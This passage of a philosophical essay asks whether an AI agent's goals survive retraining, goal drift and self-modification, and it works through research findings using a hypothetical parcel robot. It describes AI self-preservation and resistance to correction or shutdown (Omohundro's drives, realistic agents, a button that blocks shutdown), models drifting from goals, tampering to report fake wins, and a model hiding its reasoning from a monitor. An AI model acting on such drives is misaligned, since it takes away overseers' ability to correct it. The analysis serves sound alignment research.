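|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 12 | 90% |
| 18 | 80% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 31 | 20% |
| 38 | 10% |
| 50 | 5% |

An agent that had picked A 99.9 per cent of the time would take about 1,013 steps to reach the halfway point. The more thoroughly training has established a habit, the fewer alternatives the agent tries, and the less variation training has to select from. This resembles Schwartz's complaint about feathers. If A were still the rewarded bay, training would strengthen this agent's preference by only about 0.001 per step, so a theory that required *substantial* recent selection would provide the weakest grounds for assigning a function to the most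 reliable habit.

None of the theorists discusses a case like this, so the verdicts below are inferences from their theories.

| Theory | When the goal or function of reaching A ends |
|---|---|
| Selected effects, with no limit on how long ago | Never entirely, while any of the old tendency remains |
| Modern history and continuing usefulness | When the last rewarded delivery to A is no longer recent |
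| Butlin's theory | Gradually, as deliveries to B explain more of the behaviour |
| Cummins's theory, extended to goals | When no inner state sets A as the destination |
| Deployment function | When the developers decide that they want parcels at B |
| Organisational account | No goal of its own to lose, unless training counts as self-maintenance |
| Dispositional account | Around step 25, when the agent stops favouring A |

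On the modern-history account, when going to A loses its function depends heavily on how many steps count as the recent past. If 10 steps count, going to A loses its function while the agent still goes there 91 per cent of the time. If 40 count, it keeps its function until the agent goes there only 9 per cent of the time.

On the dispositional account, the point at which the goal changes depends on the threshold used. Step 25 is the natural dividing line between a preference for A and a preference for B. But if an agent must reach an outcome 90 per cent of the time for it to count as the agent's goal, the old goal ends at about step 12 and the new one begins at about step 38. Neither bay is the goal for the roughly 26 steps in between.

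The formula leaves out information that the extended version of Cummins's theory needs. A real network might set one destination, either A or B, at the start of each trip. Each trip would then have a clear goal throughout the retraining, and only the proportion of trips with each goal would change.

In variation 1, the agent is best described as gradually replacing the goal of reaching bay A with the goal of reaching bay B. Under none of the theories does anything special happen inside the agent at a particular step, and even at step 25, θ only passes through zero as it decreases. If the goal is described more coarsely, as getting parcels to a loading bay, the agent kept it throughout, but a lorry driver waiting at bay A needs the finer description because it specifies the bay.

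### When both bays pay

Now suppose the developers keep the reward for deliveries to A and add an equal reward for deliveries to B. The average reward is 1 whatever the agent does, so its slope is zero and θ stays at 2.94, apart from chance fluctuations. The agent still takes 95 per cent of its parcels to A.

But training no longer favours A over B, so on the modern-history theory the habit of choosing A eventually loses its function, even though the agent hasn't changed. Griffiths's allowance for missing mutations makes no difference here, because the agent does try B, on one trip in twenty, and training favours neither bay.

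On Schwartz's theory, by contrast, going to A keeps its function, because training once favoured trips to A for delivering parcels there, and those deliveries still earn a reward. Butlin's theory seems to imply that the agent also keeps its goal, because the old deliveries still explain why it prefers A.

Each verdict answers a reasonable question, either why the agent came to prefer A or what keeps the preference in place today. The old deliveries explain how the preference arose, but only inertia maintains it now. Godfrey-Smith accepted that inertia might preserve many biological traits, and that many statements about their functions would then be false on his theory.

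The disagreement matters only if the agent later changes. If chance fluctuations slowly move its preference from A to B, then on Schwartz's theory it has lost a habit that had a function. A modern-history theorist can say it has lost only a leftover habit, if enough time has passed. On both theories, the more general function of bringing parcels to *some* bay survives, because a parcel left in the aisle still earns no reward.

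### What fine-tuning removes and what it covers

The simplified agent cannot keep an old goal in reserve, because the same weight that used to send it to A now sends it to B. A network with millions of weights might stop going to A and still contain everything it once used to get there, such as a way to recognise the bay and a map of the route. Like a vestigial organ, this old machinery might be intact or decayed.

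Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning usually left a network's original ability in place and added a small modification on top, which they called a "wrapper". They studied small networks whose abilities they knew exactly, including some they made by translating a program directly into weights. One of these counted how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the second letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the first, so a network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding the difference. They could often restore the old ability by removing a few weights or units, or with a few steps of training on the old kind of data.

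Later work shows that the old machinery can decay, but much more slowly than the behaviour changes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in, for example, six ways. They then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only three of the six. At first, about half of the expansions a network produced were ones missing from the new text, but this share soon fell almost to zero. The network could still interpret the missing expansions correctly when they appeared in a text it had to continue, and it lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

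The two changes seem to have different causes. Fine-tuning pushes the network's output steadily in one direction, so a learning rate ten times smaller needs ten times as many steps to produce the same change. Luo and colleagues think the internal representations decay because of random variation between updates. Random changes partly cancel out, so a learning rate ten times smaller should need a hundred times as many steps to produce the same decay. Their results at three learning rates fitted both predictions. When they changed the training so that it stopped pushing against expansions the network had already dropped, the representations decayed at the same pace as before.

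This suggests that, for a network, the recent past in Griffiths's definition could be the number of training steps in which a part would noticeably decay if training did nothing to preserve it. Luo and colleagues measured something close to that, but the parallel isn't exact, because Griffiths attributes the decay of useless organs to the resources needed to produce them. The period they measured was shorter when training also shrank all the weights a little at each step (weight decay), and longer when training pulled the weights back towards their original values, so the recent past would differ between training runs. For an agent with frozen weights, the period would never end, since nothing in the network could decay. A modern-history theorist could then agree with Butlin that freezing an agent leaves its goal unchanged.

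The period would also depend on which part we ask about. The parcel agent might lose its habit of choosing bay A within a few dozen steps but keep its map of the route to A for many thousands.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural language. They trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It almost stopped producing French within the first 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to decay only after that. The model recovered its French immediately if they put French back into the training data before the decay began, but relearned it much less readily if they waited until afterwards. They found similar results with English and Turkish, but larger models that write computer code showed the pattern only in some cases. These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning on a narrower range of text, so extending the results to a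 reinforcement learner like the parcel agent is a guess.

Even deliberate erasure can be incomplete. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that traces of an erased concept survived in a network, and that fine-tuning the network on unrelated material could bring the concept back. This fine-tuning moved the weights mostly back along the path they had taken during erasure.

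Fine-tuning can still badly damage a model's abilities. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that the score on at least one benchmark collapsed in 13 of 14 combinations of model and training task. Medical training, for example, made one model better at medical questions but drastically worse at mathematical reasoning. The paper's proposed repair compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, keeps the strongest components of the change and discards the rest. But the repair uses the original weights, so its success wouldn't show that the damaged model still contained the ability.

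These experiments are about abilities, which don't establish goals, since someone who can speak French may have no wish to. If retraining left the parcel agent with an unused map of the route to A, the extended version of Cummins's theory would not count A as a goal, because the map no longer guides any choice. A dispositional account wouldn't either, unless it counted a tendency to *relearn* the old habit quickly. A modern-history theorist could call the map an intact vestige once the recent period that the theory considers had passed. The evidence doesn't favour any of these descriptions over the others.

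Behaviour alone may not show that a goal has gone for good. Two agents might both deliver everything to B, but one might go back to delivering to A after a little unrelated training. Testing how quickly each agent relearns the old habit would help tell them apart. This test would be less informative about a system that resisted retraining, as some language models have apparently tried to do.

### When pursuit shifts but the weights don't

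An agent built on a language model can change what it pursues during one long task, without any further training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this "goal drift". They had four models manage investments at a fictional firm, with a system prompt to either maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite aim but contained no direct instruction to change goals.

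The drift score measures how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent put into the right kind of stock. A fall from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, for example, gives a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 random variations. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents supposed to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents supposed to reduce emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced the drift significantly in every case.

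In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, but after longer profit phases it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it should have.

The length of the text wasn't the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that the agents were probably copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically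 significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The tested models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Over 30 rounds under pressure to abandon profit, all of these models had drift scores of almost zero.

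The models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a 30-round run in which GPT-4o mini had abandoned its goal, then let it continue for ten rounds. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to recognise the right goal but had difficulty carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Most models recovered much better after a takeover in a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but that task was simpler and was tested with only five runs per setting.

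These results are a problem for any criterion based only on training history. A model has the same weights and training history whether it takes over from an agent that kept its goal or one that drifted, yet it may pursue different goals in the two cases. Butlin could reply that training gave the model several tendencies, such as following instructions and continuing patterns, and that the earlier agent's record determines which of them prevails. That seems right, but an owner still can't tell from the training history alone what the agent is now pursuing.

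A dispositional account fits better, provided we decide what counts as the agent. If the agent is just the model, its tendencies haven't changed, because it was always disposed to continue a record like that one, and the record is part of its surroundings. If the agent is the model together with the conversation so far, which is close to what Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, it now has different tendencies and may have a different goal. The second option is more useful for deciding whether to let a particular run continue. On the extended version of Cummins's theory, the answer depends on whether the state that guides the model's choices now stands for something else, and neither study looked inside the models to find out.

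Factors other than a change of goal also raised the scores. In some of the takeover tests that included a planned switch of goals, agents spent new money correctly but failed to sell what they already held, which looks like weaker or less competent pursuit of the same goal. Unclear instructions also contributed. GPT-5-mini's scores fell sharply when Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included existing holdings.

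In another test, the researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) suggests that a system with persistent goals should keep a declared objective until it completes it or someone explicitly revises it. These models failed by that standard because the revision was explicit, though they may not have registered it. They kept their goal if it was to maximise profit, but if it was to do whatever the system prompt asked, they either lost it or failed at it. The drift score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers decide in advance which goal to score.

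## Whether a goal survives when a system rewrites itself

Retraining changes an agent from outside, as does inheriting a record of trades from an agent that had drifted from its goal. An agent that can edit its own program or build its successor has some control over what the next version is like. If it can foresee the results, it may have a reason to keep its current goal.

### The argument for keeping a goal

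The best-known version of this argument is in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. Omohundro describes an agent's goal by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Changing that function is an action, and the agent evaluates it like any other, by how good the results would be. Omohundro assumes that the agent judges those results by its current utility function. By that standard, a future self with a different goal will usually do worse.

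*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, describes an agent that loves books and an arsonist who suggests that it burn them instead. If the agent adopted the suggestion, it would spend the rest of its existence destroying what it now values. Self-improvement carries a similar risk, because an editing mistake that slightly alters the agent's goals is as permanent as the benefit of a faster algorithm. Omohundro therefore expects such agents to study themselves closely and write their goals down explicitly before they change anything. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

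He allows three exceptions. First, a utility function could refer to itself. If it values the time during which the stored function reads zero, for example, the agent can best satisfy it by overwriting the stored function. Second, if storing its utility function takes up a lot of resources, an agent might delete parts that it never expects to need. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence. Suppose a rival robot keeps stealing the parcel agent's parcels. The agent might make itself value catching thieves, even when a chase would lose it more deliveries than it saved, and let the rival know. If the threat works, the agent never has to chase anyone and delivers more parcels than before, so changing its goal serves the original one.

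Later work has examined how far the argument applies. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are picked at random, and found that rational choice is still biased towards preserving those desires, though this doesn't guarantee that an agent will preserve them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that when an agent has several goals, staying in existence doesn't necessarily serve the whole set just because it serves one of them. The same is true of keeping a goal. A parcel agent that wanted both to make deliveries and to comply with its developers might do best overall by giving up the delivery goal when they asked it to.

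### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it depends on how the agent values the future. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command instead, which resets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Whether it should use the command depends on which of three kinds of agent it is:

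- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function, and predicts that each later action will come from whatever policy it has by then.

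All three add up expected utilities in the same way:

V = E [ U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + … ]

Here Uₖ is the utility of what happens k steps from now and γ is the discount factor. The agents differ in which utility function they use to calculate Uₖ and which policy they assume when calculating the average, E.

Suppose the parcel agent has one delivery to make each day and succeeds on 80 per cent of days. A successful day has a utility of 1 and γ is 0.9. If the agent never changes, its expected utility is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 0.8 / (1 − 0.9), or 8. The agent discovers a command that would reset its utility function to 1 whatever happens. It can enter the command while making today's delivery, and the new function would take effect before the day's result is judged. After the reset, the agent would value every outcome equally and have no reason to deliver anything, so suppose it would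 stand still from tomorrow on.

| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of staying the same | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Makes no difference here | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command because it judges even today's result by the new function, which gives it a utility of 1 every day, adding up to 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. Everitt and colleagues proved that no policy is better for such an agent. The ignorant agent is indifferent between the two options because it expects to go on delivering parcels either way. It might use the command by accident, or damage its own circuits. Only the realistic agent recognises that if it used the command, it would get today's delivery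 and nothing afterwards.

Their main theorem generalises that last result. If a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, then every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. The agent can still rewrite itself to run faster or switch to an equally good course of action. An earlier theorem by Bill Hibbard had shown only that *some* best policy does not modify itself, which also holds for ignorant agents. The new theorem covers all the best policies, so it doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

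Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's success is "nearly tautological", because they measure success by the utility function it started with. The theorem still helps identify what Omohundro's argument requires. The agent must foresee how a modification will affect its later choices, and it must judge those choices by its present standard. The proofs assume that the agent knows the exact effects of every modification, which no real system does.

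A realistic agent also has disadvantages for its developers. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist having the mistake corrected. If they designed it to learn gradually what people value, and the learning works by changing its utility function, it will have an incentive to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out every kind of cheating. A realistic chess player wouldn't reset its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

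### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument has to rely on means-rationality alone, because he intends it to apply to any goal, however strange. They argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by dropping a goal, because it hasn't failed to take the means to that goal before dropping it, and it no longer has the goal afterward.

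In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines, which frustrates no goal she has that day. The claim is only that an agent that drops its goal has made no mistake in its choice of means. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Southan stressed that this isn't a prediction that AI systems will drop their goals, and accepted that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it.

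Southan and colleagues call the obvious response the "delay objection": Ronya makes her mistake on Monday, when she still wants to eat cake on Tuesday. They agree that throwing away something one will need later is normally irrational, but they make an exception for abandoning the goal itself, because the resulting failure can only happen after the agent has stopped having the goal.

The best reply came from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who adapted another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button that preserves it, but she doesn't press it. The commenter argues that people are irrational about means when they decline a necessary means to an end they have, no matter when the resulting failure comes. Marian does this on the first day, while she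 still wants the wall to be blue.

This reply seems right for goals about the world. Someone who writes a will wants certain things to happen after their death, when they will have no goals. If they wanted their niece to have the house but knowingly left the will unsigned, and the house went to a cousin, the fact that they no longer wanted anything by then would be a poor defence of leaving it unsigned. The exception that Southan and colleagues make for dropped goals seems to rest on the same defence.

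The objection works better for goals that matter to an agent only while it has them. If Ronya only wants to avoid an unsatisfied desire for cake, giving up the desire is as good as eating the cake. Several commenters compared this to an agent that judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, much like a hedonistic one. Southan rejected the comparison and suggested that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still treat failures as irrelevant once it no longer has that goal. It is unclear what judging by the present goal would then mean. Southan found it plausible that AI systems will have goals they want to preserve, but thought this would be a feature of those systems and wouldn't follow from rationality alone. So knowing that the parcel agent is rational and wants deliveries isn't enough to predict that it will keep wanting them. We also need to know whether it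 wants parcels to reach the bay tomorrow regardless of what it wants by then.

### Why a stored utility function is not enough

All three of Everitt and colleagues' agents could store the same utility function in the same file. Someone who opened the file and read "1 for each delivery" couldn't tell whether the agent would protect the file, ignore it or overwrite it. That depends on how the rest of the program uses the file.

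On the version of Cummins's theory that covers goals, how an agent uses its stored utility function also determines what its goal is. A realistic agent uses the function to choose actions that lead to deliveries, so its goal is to make deliveries. A hedonistic agent will replace the function with any other that gives higher numbers, so its goal seems to have been high numbers all along. On this view, the hedonistic agent keeps its goal when it resets its utility function, even though it never delivers another parcel. On a dispositional account, it has lost the goal of making deliveries because it no longer tends towards the bay.

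A file can also survive a change that makes it irrelevant. The parcel agent might write a new steering program that chooses movements without consulting the utility function. The file would still accurately record what the agent used to value, but it would have no effect on where the robot goes.

Whether a goal survives also depends on what the utility function refers to. Omohundro describes a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its utility function refers to the register, the robot can satisfy it by increasing the count without playing. He recommends defining utility by what should happen in the world instead. But a utility function can refer to the world only through a description of it, and a system that improves itself may replace that description.

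### When the description goes out of date

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and what can happen, and it faces an "ontological crisis" when its goal refers to things that a better model doesn't contain. Suppose an agent's job is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer say exactly what it was trying to achieve. One way out is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which it will have under any model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the room, and the agent might learn to manipulate the readings.

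His own method translates the goal. For each state s in the new model, a mapping φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state o in the old one. The new state's utility is then the average utility of those old states:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o)

De Blanc chooses the mapping by comparing the structure of the two models. With a good mapping, one can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The same should be true in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

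He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then finds out that the corridor has five places. Most people would say it should still go to the right end, though there is a weak case for stopping one step short, at the fourth place from the left. He ran a search program ten times from random starting points to find a mapping between the old places and the new ones. The best mapping matched each end with the same end and divided the middle place of the new corridor about equally between the two middle places of the old one. The right end therefore kept a utility of 1, and every other place had 0.

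The corridor is an easy case because the agent's sensors pick out the ends under both models. In variation 5, the parcel agent has nothing so convenient. Its old model put each parcel either in the bay, with a utility of 1, or elsewhere, with a utility of 0. Its new model tracks vehicles, time slots and the movement of goods. During training, every parcel in the bay first waited there and then went onto a vehicle, so there are at least two reasonable mappings:

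| State of a parcel in the new model | Mapping A: the bay is where parcels wait for a vehicle | Mapping B: the bay is where parcels go onto a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| It has a time slot, but the vehicle hasn't come | In the bay: 1 | Elsewhere: 0 |
| It is moving onto a vehicle in its time slot | In the bay: 1 | In the bay: 1 |
| It has no time slot | Elsewhere: 0 | Elsewhere: 0 |

These mappings produce different goals. Suppose the agent has time either to queue ten parcels for tomorrow's lorry or to put six on a van that is there now. Under mapping A, queueing is worth 10 and loading the van is worth 6, so the agent queues the parcels. Under mapping B, queueing is worth nothing, so it loads the van. Under a third mapping that divides the waiting state equally between "in the bay" and "elsewhere", queueing would be worth 5, and the agent would load the van.

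De Blanc's criterion might favour one mapping for preserving the agent's predictions, but that mapping need not preserve what the agent was trying to bring about. He calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a different method for agents that learn their own models. The designer specifies the objects that matter, and the agent looks for whatever matches the specification in its learned model. The designer might specify the bay as "the place where the robot sets parcels down and vehicles collect them". This works as long as the new model still contains places, but the parcel agent's new model has divided up what used to be one place.

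None of the theories of function and goals addresses such a case directly, so their implications for variation 5 have to be inferred. An etiological theorist can check what triggered the reward during training. If it was a sensor in the floor that registered a parcel as soon as it touched the ground, then training kept the behaviour because it got parcels to the place where they wait, which favours mapping A. The agent keeps its goal if those past deliveries still explain what it does under the new model. On the extended version of Cummins's theory, the agent keeps its goal if the state that now guides its choices stands for the same outcome as before. The two mappings give different answers on that point, so the theory can't settle the case until someone has established what such states stand for.

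Dispositional accounts handle variation 5 best, because they don't require the agent to have a word for the bay. An observer who still thinks in terms of the bay can record where the parcels end up before and after the update. Both mappings might lead to the same behaviour on an ordinary day, when parcels wait briefly and then leave on a vehicle. The observer would therefore need to include days when the vans come late or not at all. The robot's deployment function stays the same as long as people use it for deliveries. On the organisational account, an agent with frozen weights has no goal of its own that a new model could take away.

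### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants its goal to survive has to find out whether a proposed successor shares that goal. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem for agents that act only on proof. It calls an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

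Suppose the parcel agent acts only after proving that the action is safe for its parcels, and it wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule. If the successor had only a fixed list of movements, the old agent could check each one. But a more capable successor will devise plans that the old agent can't anticipate. The old agent knows only that the successor will have proved each plan safe. To conclude that the plans will in fact be safe, it has to assume that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the old agent must therefore trust its own proof system.

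A theorem of mathematical logic, proved by Martin Löb in 1955, makes this impossible in general. It applies to any formal system strong enough to describe its own proofs. If such a system proves the statement "if this system proves P, then P is true", it also proves P. A system that proved this statement for every P would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The old agent can still prove that a system with weaker axioms is reliable, and could approve a successor that used one. But that successor could approve only an even weaker one, and after many successors, the agent would be able to prove very little. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the "Löbian obstacle".

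The obstacle arises from the demand for proof. The parcel agent is a trained network, and it would more plausibly test candidate successors in a simulated warehouse and count the deliveries. No theorem prevents that, but it gives weaker evidence than a proof would. And if the agent tested its successor only with the lamp above the bay, it would learn no more about the successor's goal than its developers learned about its own.

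Löb's theorem limits what the old agent can prove about whether its successor has the same goal. It doesn't prevent the successor from having that goal, and an outside observer with other methods might be able to determine whether it does.

### Has the successor kept the goal?

In variation 4, the parcel agent produces a new system that takes over the warehouse and may share none of the agent's weights. The table below assumes that the successor's weights or rules are fixed by the time it starts work, and distinguishes two ways the old agent could have made it. The entries are also inferences.

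| Theory | It learned from a reward that the old agent chose | It follows rules that the old agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin's theory | Yes, if its learning kept the behaviour for the same deliveries | No, it has no goals |
| Selected effects, for functions only | Functions from its own training | Functions from its maker, or from trials |
| Cummins's theory, extended to goals | Yes, if an inner state sets the same destination | Yes, if the rules include such a state |
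| Deployment function | Same function if people use it for deliveries | Same function if people use it for deliveries |
| Organisational account | No, it has no goal of its own | No, it has no goal of its own |
| Dispositional account | Yes, if it tends towards the bay in the same range of conditions | Yes, if it tends towards the bay in the same range of conditions |

When an agent chooses a successor because it serves a goal, a selected-effects theory counts this as selection only if the choice depends on what earlier instances of the design have done. Suppose the agent builds twenty candidates, runs them all in simulation, and keeps copies of the one that delivers the most parcels. The copies then exist because earlier instances of the same design delivered parcels. But if the agent builds only one successor, because it calculates that the design will deliver parcels, that successor exists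 because of a prediction, and no earlier instance of it has delivered anything. A theorist who requires past effects has to find another source for its functions, most naturally Millikan's derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it as a means to an end.

On Butlin's theory, neither route necessarily gives the successor a *goal*. Programmed rules don't make a system an agent, so if the old agent wrote a flawless set of rules for getting parcels to the bay, its own goal would end and only a function would survive. That is strange if we think of the old agent as trying to make its goal last, but less so if it wanted parcels in the bay, since the rules achieve that whether or not anything still has it as a goal.

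On Butlin's theory, a successor that learns for itself has a goal, but it may not be the old agent's goal. Even if the old agent chooses the reward, the successor may learn to follow the lamp.

The organisational account seems to fit only partly an agent that protects its own goal. The goal guides the agent's actions, and those actions prevent changes to the goal, so the goal helps to maintain the system that maintains it. On Capraru's formula, this comes close to giving the goal state a function. But Barandiaran and Rama compare a single self-sustaining habit to a parasite, and a single self-sustaining goal seems no better. In their picture, an animal's goals ultimately serve its upkeep, whereas this agent maintains itself for the sake of its goal and will have itself switched off once its successor is ready. Salmon that die after spawning do something similar, and the account already had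 difficulty with functions that extend into the next generation.

The hard case for dispositional accounts is a successor far more able than the agent it replaces. Suppose two candidates both deliver in all 100 trials the developers designed for the old agent. Both can also do things the old agent couldn't, such as forcing a locked door or ordering goods online. When the bay is locked, the first candidate waits for someone to open it and the second breaks in. When there are no parcels left, the second orders more so that it can deliver them. Both have all the old agent's tendencies, but those tendencies don't determine which candidate is more faithful to it, because the old agent never had these options.

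A dispositional theorist could say that both have kept the goal of getting parcels to the bay, and that the old agent's goal was indefinite about locked doors. That is a reasonable description of the past, but it does little to reassure the warehouse owner, since "the same goal" now covers a robot that breaks down doors. Testing the successor only on what the old agent could do would miss the difference, so the trials have to include what only the successor can do. The developers will then have to decide which behaviour they want, because they can't infer it from the old agent's record.

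### Goals that accept updates

A realistic agent resists correction, which is a serious problem if its original goal was wrong. AI safety researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it has no incentive to avoid changes that its developers make through the proper channels. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one.

In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid towards a target. It has to pass a tile where it may receive a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere on the grid blocks such requests. If the designers forbid it to refuse requests, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back and forth over the tile to trigger a request. Penalising the button as well would work here, but in a more complicated setting nobody could list every way of blocking a request.

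The transformation has three parts. It first lets the agent refuse updates without losing reward, so the agent never has a reason to take a detour to avoid them. It then makes the agent short-sighted by setting the discount factor to 0 and rewarding each action immediately with its estimated long-run value under the *old* goal, calculated as if the agent would refuse all updates. Finally, it adds a small bonus to any action on which the agent is willing to accept an update. The bonus doesn't depend on whether an update comes, so the agent gains nothing by provoking one.

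Suppose the parcel agent passes a point where its developers send a shutdown request half the time. The numbers here are invented, with a bonus of 0.01:

| Action | Value under the old goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the bay and refuse requests | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Go straight to the bay and accept requests | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Press the button first and refuse requests | 0.80 | 0.80 |
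| Press the button first and accept requests | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The best action under the old goal is to go straight to the bay and refuse, while under the new goal the agent takes the same route but accepts.

Hudson proved that the resulting goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance, provided that the old goal's own survival had no value under that goal and that an action has the same results whichever goal motivates it. However, an agent has no incentive to avoid blocking updates when it can do so without giving anything up. In grid experiments, ordinary training produced agents that resisted updates, and the transformation prevented this. A version written into a language model's prompt greatly reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. Hudson also describes an extension that makes any new agents the first one creates corrigible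 too.

Whether the altered agent has kept its first goal depends on the theory. Hudson defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor, and the transformation replaces both, so by that definition the goal is new. On a dispositional account, the goal looks the same but less persistent. The agent tends towards the bay exactly as before until a request arrives, but that kind of disturbance now stops it when it used to carry on. The extended version of Cummins's theory gives a similar answer if the agent still compares its possible movements by how well they would get parcels to the bay. The agent makes these comparisons on the false assumption that it will refuse every update, much as an employee might keep making sensible plans for a project that the firm may cancel.

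This is a borderline case under Butlin's theory. An agent that learned only from immediate rewards wouldn't count as having goals, and the transformed agent is short-sighted in that sense. But each immediate reward includes an estimate of what the action will lead to. If the agent learned to estimate this from the results of its own deliveries, its behaviour still depends on learning that was sensitive to later consequences.

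If the old agent were realistic, it would not choose this transformation, because by its own standard going straight to the bay is worth 0.90 if it refuses requests and 0.45 if it accepts them. Its developers would have to make the change before it could stop them.
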